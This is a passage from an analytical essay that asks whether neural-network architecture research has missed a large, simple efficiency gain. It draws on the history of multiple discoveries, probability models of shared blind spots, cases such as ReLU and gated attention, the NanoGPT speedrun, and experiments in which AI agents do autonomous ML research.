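*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found stronger signs of inequality. It examined Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's later list of 1,434, 880 cases from the protein database, and groups of influential papers from a large citation index. In all four, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict.

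Their fourth data set is the weakest. They treat two papers as versions of one discovery if both displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper and drop the old one. By this test Alan Turing and Alonzo Church made the same discovery, because their papers both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper. That's reasonable for Turing and Church, but two papers can make an older one obsolete in different ways. The other three data sets don't have this problem.

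Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. I think the unequal pattern suggests otherwise. If a few ideas account for a large part of the rediscoveries, the other ideas have fewer finders than the average suggests, so more of them will have none.

Whether this is worrying depends on which ideas are hard to find. In structural biology, researchers crowd into the valuable problems. Clancy reports that the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and that more teams worked on proteins with features that usually attract citations. If searchers always crowded into the important problems, the ideas they missed would mostly be minor.

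Clancy worries about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will look for them. Potter replies that his list contains several such inventions, including electrical induction, and multiples are still common on it. But he calls this evidence weak because he didn't separate these inventions from the ones people knew were important.

### A blind spot that everybody shares

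In the models so far, each searcher has an independent chance of finding an idea. The ironmasters who kept their air cold did not have independent chances, because they all held the same belief about cold air.

Suppose there is a chance c that everyone in a field shares an assumption that rules an idea out. If they don't share one, each of n searchers finds the idea with probability q. The chance that nobody finds it is

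c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as the crowd grows, but the first doesn't change. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.1:

| Searchers | Chance of a miss with no shared blind spot | With c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 43% |
| 300 | 5% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10.004% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 10% |

After the first few hundred people, adding more searchers barely lowers the chance of a miss. Another 9,000 would lower it by 0.004 percentage points, whereas halving c would lower it by five.

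The low-hanging-fruit argument relies on the middle column. If a thousand independent searchers each have a one in a hundred chance of finding an idea, at least one of them almost certainly will. Critics of the argument need only the last column, but they must show that c isn't negligible. The Jacobian counterexample and the exponent of 9/4 may both be cases of a shared blind spot, though a problem that was hard for other reasons would look much the same from outside.

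Multiples don't help estimate c. In a field of 1,000 searchers with q = 0.01, about ten people find each idea that the blind spot doesn't cover. A historian would see that practically every discovery was a multiple, estimate μ at 10, and calculate that researchers miss one idea in 22,000, when they actually miss one in ten. Merton argued that scientists find the same things because the same social and intellectual forces act on all of them. Those forces could also give them the same blind spots.

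Adding searchers who don't share the assumption reduces the chance of a miss far more than adding the same number who do. A hundred outsiders, also with q = 0.01, have a 63% chance of finding an idea that everyone else is blind to. Adding them to the crowd of 1,000 cuts the overall chance of a miss from 10% to under 4%. Splitting the original crowd into two groups of 500 with independent blind spots would help even more. If each group has a 0.1 chance of being blind to the idea, each misses it about 10.6% of the time, and both miss it only about 1.1% of the time.

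The First World War created roughly this split, because scientists on each side largely lost access to the other side's journals and conferences. In research that Clancy describes, the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike each year until the war ended, which suggests that the groups were drifting towards different questions.

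The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told *The New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. The separation had produced ideas that Americans didn't have, but it had also kept Diaconis from learning about them.

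*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports an experiment with 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better solutions to complex statistical problems. The experiment varied how efficiently information could travel within each group, and groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. A likely reason is that people who see the current leader's solution immediately will copy it, which leaves fewer people trying anything else. Participants adopted only solutions that were better than their own, so a promising approach that started badly had little chance of being adopted.

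On this evidence, fast communication should help architecture researchers use a good idea once somebody has it, but it may reduce the variety of ideas they start from.

### How concentrated real search is

Researchers can miss an idea without sharing any false belief about it, because most of them work elsewhere. If 900 of 1,000 researchers work in an area that doesn't contain the improvement, only the other 100 can find it. With q = 0.01, the chance that all 100 miss it is 37%. If 990 work elsewhere, the chance that the other ten miss it is 90%. Counting all 1,000 as searchers would put the chance of a miss at 0.004% in both cases.

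Biomedical research seems to be concentrated in this way. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* examines how scientists combine known facts about chemical compounds, genes and diseases. For example, if one fact links a compound to a gene and another links that gene to a disease, the compound might affect the disease. Scientists publish only a small percentage of the possible connections. They make a connection faster when the original facts appeared close together in the citation network, so what they try next depends partly on whose work they already read.

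A small percentage isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. Many combinations are worthless, and scientists may have tried some and not published the failures. The effect of closeness is harder to explain without neglect. Related facts tend to appear in related papers, which could account for some of it, but there's no other obvious reason why the useful combinations should lie near each other in the citation network.

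Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues reported in 2015 that biomedical researchers tend to choose experiments close to molecules already known to be important, and that their choices have become more cautious over time. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans addressed recognition more than search, arguing that in very large fields attention goes to papers that are already well cited, so it is hard for new ideas to get noticed.

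Researchers often have good reason to work near a known success, because they are more likely to publish something this year and most distant ideas are bad. But the ten-thousandth person in a popular area adds very little to the field, as both the model with unequal ideas and the model with shared blind spots show.

### What to conclude from a failed search

A crowd that has searched and found nothing has given us some evidence that there was nothing to find. The strength of that evidence depends on d, the chance that the crowd would have found an improvement if one existed. If we thought beforehand that an improvement existed with probability p, the probability after the failed search is

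p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

If half of 1,000 fields contain a large simple improvement (p = 0.5) and searchers find 90% of these improvements (d = 0.9), they find 450 of the 500. That leaves 550 fields in which they found nothing, and 50 of those contain an improvement. The probability that any one of the 550 fields contains an improvement is therefore 50/550, or about 9%.

A shared blind spot limits d. If c is 0.1, d can't exceed 0.9 however many people search, so the crowd's failure can't lower a starting probability of 50% below 9%. The failure of a second search that also had a 90% chance of success would lower the 9% to about 1%, but only if it were independent of the first failure. If the second search had the same blind spot, its failure would barely change the probability.

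The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability beforehand | After failure, d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

Two people can therefore agree that a crowd finds nine in ten of the improvements that exist but disagree about whether one remains to be found. Someone who started at 90% should now think the odds are nearly even, while someone who started at 10% should put them at about 1 in 90. The number of searchers helps determine d but is not evidence about p.

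## Simple changes found late in neural network research

Many researchers work on neural network architecture, and the field has its own short history of simple changes. The value of these changes is easier to measure than that of changes to looms or furnaces, because researchers can train the old and new designs on the same data and compare the results.

### Residual connections and the ReLU

In most networks before 2015, each layer's output replaced its input. A residual connection adds the input back, so a layer that receives x and computes F(x) passes on x + F(x). When changing x wouldn't help, the layer only has to keep F(x) close to zero, whereas an ordinary layer has to learn to copy x.

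Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections in December 2015 and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without the connections, their network's error rate rose from 27.9% at 18 layers to 28.5% at 34. With them, the error rate at 34 layers fell to 25.0%, but at 18 layers it barely changed. Anyone who had tried the idea only at 18 layers would probably have dropped it. Other groups soon confirmed the gain, and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes the connections as standard in nearly all modern architectures.

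The lag was at most three years, and perhaps under one, because people could train networks of twenty or thirty layers only with the graphics processors of about 2012 and with methods for keeping the numbers in range that matured in 2014 and early 2015. A more complicated version, Highway Networks, had come out earlier in 2015. Part of the idea had been in print for 18 years, because the LSTM, a 1997 design for reading sequences, used a similar addition to carry information from one step to the next.

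The ReLU, Yudkowsky's example of a trick that went unnoticed for twenty years, took much longer to catch on. This function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a network in 1969, but most researchers kept to smooth curves such as the sigmoid until about 2010. The AlexNet paper reported in 2012 that a four-layer image network with ReLUs reached a given error rate six times as fast as the same network with a smooth curve. A sixfold speedup from one line of code is about the best example there could be in support of the reply to the low-hanging-fruit argument. But the field was small for most of those forty years, because interest in neural networks revived only when computers became fast enough. Smooth curves also cause fewer problems in shallow networks, which were all that most researchers had the computing power to train.

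### The gate on attention outputs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer's attention layers, each token has a list of numbers called its value vector. For each token, a component called an attention head computes a weighted average of the value vectors of that token and the ones before it, with larger weights for tokens that seem relevant. The weights always add up to 1.

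Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that multiplies an attention head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 calculated from the current token. In an ordinary transformer, a head must assign all its attention weight to tokens even when none are relevant, and in their ungated model 46.7% of the attention went to the first token of the text. The gate lets the head reduce its output instead, and with it the first token's share fell to 4.8%.

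The team works on Alibaba's Qwen models, so it could run large tests. It measured perplexity, which is 6 if the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. In a model with 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the gate cut perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. A smaller version, with one gate number per head, reached 5.79 with 1.6 million extra parameters. Adding 400 million parameters to other parts of the model instead lowered perplexity to 5.96 at best. Gating added less than 2% to the running time.

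We can turn these figures into a rough compute multiplier. Training an ungated 1.7-billion-parameter model on 8.75 times as much text cut its perplexity from 7.50 to 6.18. At that rate, the gate helped as much as about 15% more training in the shorter run and 10% more in the longer one. The same rate gives multipliers of 1.5 for the team's deeper network and 1.7 for its 15-billion-parameter model, though it may not hold for those models. The estimates therefore range from about 1.1 to 1.7.

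All the parts existed when the transformer appeared in 2017, so the lag was eight years. The delay was mostly in recognizing the gate's value. DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 used the same kind of gate in 2021, and Qiu and colleagues list several language models that had gates in their attention layers. Those designs combined the gate with another change, and people credited the other change with the improvement. For instance, one method used gates to choose among several versions of each attention head. When the Qwen team cut the number of versions to one, which left nothing to choose, most of the gain remained.

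Outside confirmation of the gate's benefit is mixed. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the gate at Tencent in a 1.2-billion-parameter model that also had QK-norm, a rescaling step inside attention. The model with both averaged 48.6% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for QK-norm alone and 48.3% for neither. However, they trained on 23 billion tokens, while the Qwen team's shortest runs used 400 billion.

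### Two candidates from 2026

For each token, attention averages a set of value vectors that includes the token's own. Including it is partly redundant, because the residual connection already carries the token's own information past the attention layer. *Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) removes this overlap with two lines of code that subtract the part of the attention output that lies along the token's own value vector. For example, if the output is (3, 4) and the value vector is (2, 0), the result is (0, 4).

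Zhai, a researcher at Apple, trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens. His version beat the ordinary model's average score on eight benchmarks by 0.26 points at 0.7 billion parameters, 1.03 at 1.3 billion and 1.36 at 2.7 billion, though at each size it did worse on at least one benchmark. He had tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for the ordinary model, which if anything put his own at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues found that repeating a run with different random numbers moved their own twelve-benchmark average by about 0.2 points, so the smallest of Zhai's gains could easily be luck, but the other two look real.

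A group of Yale students confirmed that the idea has some benefit at a smaller scale. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), written by one of them, describes trying it in a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The plain version just missed the required quality in every run. The students then let each head learn how much of the overlap to subtract, and this version set a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the old record, which is a multiplier of about 1.007. The idea was feasible from 2017, so its lag was almost nine years, but no one has shown that the field lost much by waiting.

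Ordinary residual connections add up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that this sum grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead gives each layer its own weights for those outputs. In the formula given by *Depth Memory* (2026), a layer scores every earlier output by how well it matches a list of numbers learned for that layer, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. This is the 2017 attention calculation applied to layers instead of tokens.

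Zhao and colleagues tried this too, and their benchmark average fell by 6.1 points. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses a version of it. Its developers group the layers into blocks of eight to save memory. They also added a learned scale factor because it helped in their experiments, while Zhao and colleagues made no adjustments for individual methods. The Tencent model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, rose by 13%. That is so much worse than an ordinary transformer that the settings or the implementation may be at fault, but nobody has found the cause.

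DeepSeek chose another replacement for the residual connection. Its paper *mHC* (2025) notes that the connection had kept its original form for a decade. A 2024 method called Hyper-Connections carries several parallel copies of the running sum and learns how to mix them. DeepSeek's version requires each row and column of the mixing table to add up to 1, which keeps signals from growing out of control. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this version in the company's main models. In the Tencent test, Hyper-Connections without this constraint lost 2.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down during training at 3 billion.

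| Change | Feasible | Published | Measured gain | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | By 1969 | 1969, in wide use after 2010 | Six times faster in a small image network | Confirmed |
| Residual connection | 2012–2015 | 2015 | Error down from 28.5% to 25.0% at 34 layers | Confirmed |
| Gate on attention | 2017 | 2021 for proteins, 2025 for language | Multiplier of roughly 1.1–1.7 | No gain at 1.2 billion parameters |
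| Exclusive Self Attention | 2017 | 2026 | 0.3–1.4 benchmark points | Small gain in a speed contest |
| Attention Residuals | 2017 | 2026 | Disputed | Much worse in one test, in use in another model |

These cases suffer from the usual selection on the outcome, and the recent ones are on the list because somebody thought they looked promising.

### A speed contest with dated records

The contest that the students entered is more useful because its records form a complete series. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants must train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text it hasn't seen. They can change the architecture, the training procedure and the software, but not the data. The starting point, in May 2024, was a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019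 language model.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records from 36 contributors up to March 2026. Together, these records cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In June, the company Recursive cut it to 77.5 seconds, bringing the total speed-up to about 35-fold.

No single change did anything like that much. These are the five largest steps among the first 21 records:

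| Record | Change | Minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, better encoding of word positions | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3, October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5, October 2024 | QK-norm, squared ReLU, new starting weights, padding | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 9, November 2024 | Extra skip connections, training adjustments, a cap on outputs | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
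| 12, November 2024 | New attention pattern and the software to run it | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |

The next 56 records brought a factor of only about 2.1 between them.

Muon, the contest's best-known product, is an optimizer rather than an architectural change. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting the weights after each training step. Ordinary updates tend to change a matrix of weights a lot in a few directions and very little in others. Muon makes these changes more even, using a matrix calculation from 1933. Jordan reports that it reaches the same result with about a third less training text, and METR notes that the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with it.

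Architecture's share of the total is harder to determine because most of the big steps mix several kinds of change. Going by Jordan's descriptions of the first 21 records, four steps were purely architectural and together contributed a factor of 1.3. Seven were purely training or software and contributed a factor of 2.1, and the other nine were mixed and contributed 5.7. So architecture contributed a factor of at least 1.3 and at most 7.4 out of 15. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* assigned each record to a single category with the help of Claude and found that architecture played the largest role.

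Most of the speed-up came from existing techniques, such as QK-norm, which dates from 2020. METR traced each idea to its source and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries brought a speed-up of 6.7 times, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Muon contributed a factor of 1.26 to that last figure, and the other inventions together contributed about 1.3. That is roughly how much two years of open competition gained from ideas the rest of the field had missed, at least for a model this small.

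The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. Then it fell by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and many of the new tricks hadn't appeared anywhere else. One later record came from an AI agent that noticed the program had been ignoring one of its own settings, though dozens of people had been reading the code for months.

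Some changes that would help a larger model can't help here. The Yale students tried several optimizers that average over a long history, but those need more than 1,500 steps to become effective, and a run now lasts about 1,450. Starting with short texts and moving to longer ones should have saved about three seconds, but it lost more than that because the software had to recompile the program at each change of length.

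The contest's gains seem to shrink somewhat in larger models, though they don't vanish. When Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a language test, which cost 2.5 times as much with Karpathy's program. On the small model, the same version was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. The two comparisons use different tests, so the difference is only suggestive. Karpathy has since added many of the contest's changes to nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot. In a January 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy puts the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 at about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten of that reduction.

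### What AI agents found in tuned code

In March 2026 Karpathy gave the nanochat code, which he had already tuned by hand, to an AI agent in a setup he called autoresearch. The agent changes the code, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. After about 700 experiments it had cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's quality from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. About 20 changes produced this 1.12x speedup, an average of roughly 0.6% each. The agent found them on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on a 24-layer model.

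Two of the finds were plain oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing multiplier in the attention layers and a group of weights that had no regularization, a standard way to keep weights from growing too large. Many of the other gains probably came from better settings. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces part of the log of an 83-experiment run that kept 15 changes. Most of the kept changes in that part adjust settings such as learning rates and batch sizes, and a few alter the architecture, for example by shortening attention windows.

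Fortune (2026) reports that automated architecture search had existed for years, but Karpathy considered it far less powerful than autoresearch. Later systems have done somewhat better than his first attempt. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes a system that reached the previous best result on a nanochat task 1.3 times as fast. On the speed contest, it improved the record only from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

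The AI company Prime Intellect ran the largest experiments, though it let its agents change only the optimizer and related settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs and reached the target in 2,930 training steps, against a human record of 2,990. They did this by combining methods people had already published. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

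Models in Prime Intellect's previous experiment could read other people's entries, so the company cut off internet access for the next one, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. In it, 18 models started at 3,290 steps, and the human record by then was 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, a 1.21-fold improvement on the starting point. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

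These runs show how searchers miss useful ideas. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one unlucky run, or took their own programming errors as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful method twice that way. The strongest models retried failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and some then worked. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it started testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together.

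These results are evidence against a large, simple gain within easy reach at this scale, because an agent that tries hundreds of changes on a small model should notice a multiplier of 3. But nearly all of Prime Intellect's models found the same winning ideas, and they learned from the same published research as human researchers did, so they could have the same blind spots.

### Controlled comparisons

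Papers that propose a change to the transformer nearly always report a gain. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues investigated why almost nobody used these changes. They tested more than 40 of them in the same codebase, using a model of about 220 million parameters, and most gave no improvement.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 newer changes and the larger model of 1.2 billion parameters. They gave every version the same data, computing power and training settings, and trained the ordinary model three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Six changes improved the score by more than chance usually would. But with 19 tests, about one will look significant by luck, and only two of the six passed a stricter test that corrects for this. One of those two, a rearrangement of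 the rescaling steps, broke down in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters.

Of the 19 changes tested, only Softpick held up. It changes one line of the attention calculation. In the form Zhao and colleagues describe, it subtracts the average weight from every attention weight and sets negative results to zero, so a head can ignore irrelevant tokens completely. Softpick raised the average benchmark score from 48.3% to 49.2%, and the effect was still positive at 3 billion parameters. Five of the other changes made the model clearly worse.

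So most published improvements are small or depend on the conditions under which their inventors tested them. This helps us judge new candidates, but we learn less from it about what the field has overlooked. Zhao and colleagues could only test published changes, and they chose them to cover several categories rather than at random.

The design can also lead researchers to reject good changes, because the shared settings suit the ordinary transformer and a new component may need different ones. Qiu and colleagues found that their gate lets a model train at a higher learning rate. At one learning rate, their ordinary model broke down while the gated version got its best perplexity. A comparison that holds the learning rate fixed leaves out that part of the benefit. djdumpling noticed a similar obstacle in the speed contest, where a replacement has to beat a component that skilled people have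 spent months tuning. An addition only has to improve the existing model, which may be why Exclusive Self Attention succeeded after a couple of dozen other attempts.

Loss can also be misleading. In the Tencent test, replacing the usual attention weights with a simpler function, the sigmoid, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. The speed contest uses loss as its only measure of quality, so a change could win even if it made the model much worse on benchmarks.

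### Gains that grow with scale

By one estimate, better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by replacing components of a small modern transformer, including its activation function, positional encoding and optimizer, with older versions. Most components improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. The measured figure was only 7.9, so some of the improvements overlapped.

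They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one, and they extrapolated that it would reach about 77 at the scale of the largest models of 2017. The gains from the smaller changes made since 2017 did not grow in this way.

This reasoning accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. The change from LSTMs to transformers supplies a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding about how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more text, supplies another 3.7, though it concerns training rather than architecture. Because gains multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the total and the transformer alone for about 72%.

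The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had about 6,000 times as many, so the figure of 352 depends on a straight-line trend continuing far beyond the data. The direction of the result is better supported than its size, because the gap was already widening within the measured range.

The transformer is relevant to the low-hanging-fruit argument because its advantage was much smaller at small scale. It took more than a few lines of code, though, and it wasn't especially late, since attention had come into use in translation only three years earlier, in 2014. Suppose a simple change has a multiplier of 1.01 in a small test, and the multiplier rises by 60% with each tenfold increase in computing power. After five increases it would be 1.01 × 1.6⁵, or about 10.6. In the speed contest, a 1% gain is hardly bigger than the chance variation between two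 runs, so a researcher who tested the change there would probably discard it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better method gives no benefit until there is enough computing power to use it. Automated researchers with too little computing power could then discover excellent methods and see no improvement.

We do not know how many changes behave like this. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, finds no strong sign of it in the speed contest. The gains there look much the same at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and are slightly larger in the small model. This is partly to be expected, because the contest rewards only changes that help a small model. Some of these changes may work at only one size, and Jordan doubts that the cap on outputs would help a much larger network.

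Exclusive Self Attention may or may not help much in larger models. Its benefit rose with each of Zhai's three model sizes and was larger for longer texts. If that continues, the two-line change could considerably improve a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But the smallest of the three gains is within the noise, leaving only two points for a trend, and his largest model had 2.7 billion parameters. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) has since used the method to generate images, but that doesn't show how it performs at larger scale.

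## How likely architecture research is to have missed a large simple gain

This section estimates the chance that a large simple gain exists today and nobody has found it. Here, a large simple gain means a change to the architecture of language models that can be described on one page, runs on existing processors, and has a compute multiplier of at least 10 over the best published practice.

### What a multiplier of 10 means

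A multiplier depends on the scale of training, so the event must specify a scale. Gundlach and colleagues write the multiplier as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one does with C. The same method can have a multiplier of 1 for a small model and 10 for a large one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the leading models of 2025 used roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. If we take C to be 10²⁵, a qualifying change would make it possible to train an equally good model with 10²⁴ operations.

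The comparison has to be with the best practice because a weak baseline inflates the efficiency multiplier. A change that makes a model ten times as efficient as an untuned transformer may make it only three times as efficient as a tuned one.

Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a multiplier of 10 equals 2.1 years of ordinary progress, and a multiplier of 2 equals less than eight months. Ten separate changes with multipliers of 1.26 would also combine to give 10, but they wouldn't count as the event, which is a single change.

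Single changes of this size are rare. For mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the network's weights, Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of a factor of 2, taken from the literature. Only the transformer clearly passed a factor of 10. They extrapolate a factor of 77 for it, and mention other estimates of 60 and of 20 to 50 for models from about that time. The transformer's equations fit on a page, so it would have met the definition in 2016.

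### Architecture research beside earlier fields

The table compares architecture research with three kinds of search in which people overlooked something.

| | Iron furnaces before 1828 | Error-correcting codes before 1993 | Famous mathematical problems | Neural network architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | A couple of hundred furnaces at most | Many specialists | A few or many, depending on the problem | Thousands |
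| Independence | Low, since all trusted cold air | Mixed, with shared textbooks but two schools | Low where all began with the same step | Low, since most start from the transformer |
| Cost of a test | A furnace's output | About a day of computing by 1980 | Time and paper | From a few dollars to millions |
| Reward | Lower fuel bills | Money and reputation | Reputation | Money and reputation, both large |
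| Record of failures | Little | Little | Little | Little, and companies hide successes too |
| Dependence on current hardware | Slight | Heavy | Slight | Heavy |
| Years of intense search | About 50 | 45, some ten of them with adequate computers | Decades | Under 15, nine of them with the transformer |

The number of searchers is the clearest difference. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR, another large conference, received 19,525 submissions for 2026, 68% more than the year before, and had 21,674 reviewers, according to its fact sheet.

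These papers cover all of machine learning, and some of the authors are beginners. According to ICLR's 2027 rules, about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the list of reviewers. The other 15,600 or so had at least one author whom the organizers trusted to review papers. If one in ten of those submissions concerned architecture, which is a guess, that one conference received about 1,600 of them. Most papers have several authors, and companies employ other researchers who don't publish, so "thousands of searchers" seems right.

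Their independence is more doubtful. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the artificial-intelligence category grew fastest on the preprint server arXiv, and that its titles and abstracts have become more alike since November 2022. This is weak evidence that the ideas became more alike, because many authors moved to the same subject, language models, and perhaps used the same chatbots to polish their abstracts. But it suggests that doubling the number of papers doesn't double the variety of things people try.

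Much of the search for better architectures has also been recent. If NeurIPS submissions had grown since 2017 at their average rate for 2020 to 2025, half of the submissions from 2017 to 2025 would have come in 2023 to 2025.

### What a convincing test costs

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computing used in the experiments each original paper reported. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100 processors. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much computing costs about $56 today.

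These totals leave out failed experiments and most later checks on larger models. The computing used for a typical innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing that a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, or $1.4 million at the same prices. Barnett's catalogue also leaves out innovations that their inventors kept secret. Nine of the 36 innovations are mainly faster ways to do the same mathematics, which need hardly any training to check.

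A searcher can work upwards from small models:

| Operations in one training run | Cost at the same prices |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | $1,400 |
| 10²² | $14,000 |
| 10²³ | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million |

Taking one idea through the first three sizes costs about $155,000, before any tuning. A company with 1,000 ideas could test them all at the smallest size for $1.4 million, but taking them all through the three sizes would cost $155 million, so it will drop most of them after the smallest test. Many researchers stop even earlier. Each 1.2-billion-parameter model in the Tencent comparison of 19 changes took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/60,000 of the scale that matters here.

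However, a true multiplier of 10 makes its own final test cheaper. Its inventor could train the new design with 10²⁴ operations and see whether it matches an existing model that took 10²⁵. That training run would cost $1.4 million, which a large company would pay if the smaller tests were promising enough.

### Which premises hold

The low-hanging-fruit argument is strongest for changes that already help in small models. Thousands of people can each test such a change for the price of a meal, and a tenfold gain is much larger than the random variation between training runs. The rewards are also large enough that anyone who saw even a threefold gain would have every reason to pursue it.

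The argument applies poorly to changes that help only in large models. Few people can afford to test such changes, and those who can must choose which ideas to test. The history of scaling rules suggests that a whole field can go wrong in this way. The Chinchilla rule corrected one that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues explain that Kaplan's estimates were wrong partly because the test models were small. The two rules gave nearly the same efficiency within the range Kaplan tested and diverged only beyond it. The error was about training, and correcting it improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 at most scales. It is also unclear how many developers followed the old rule. Still, the field was already crowded, and small tests could not have exposed the mistake.

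Shared starting designs add to the problem. A researcher who begins with a tuned transformer will mostly find changes that improve a tuned transformer. A very different design has to compete with nine years of adjustments to the transformer and with software written to make transformers fast on current processors. The tenfold change, though short enough to describe on a page, could therefore look worse than the transformer until somebody had put months of work into it.

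### An illustrative estimate

The rule for updating after a failed search uses two probabilities. Here, p is the chance, before the search, that there was a tenfold change to find, and d is the chance that searchers would have found it by now. Different classes of historical cases suggest different values for both.

The record of neural networks gives the highest estimate. One tenfold change in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 implies about 0.8 expected changes in the nine years since 2017, and about a 56% chance of at least one. Rounding down gives a p of 50%. The transformer arrived three years after attention came into use in translation. If changes are found an average of three years after they become feasible, and they become feasible at a steady rate, searchers would already have found about 70% of those that became feasible since 2017. Given that none has been found, the chance that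 one is still missing is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), or 23%. But this estimate rests on a single event, and one event in eleven years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every two years to one every 400.

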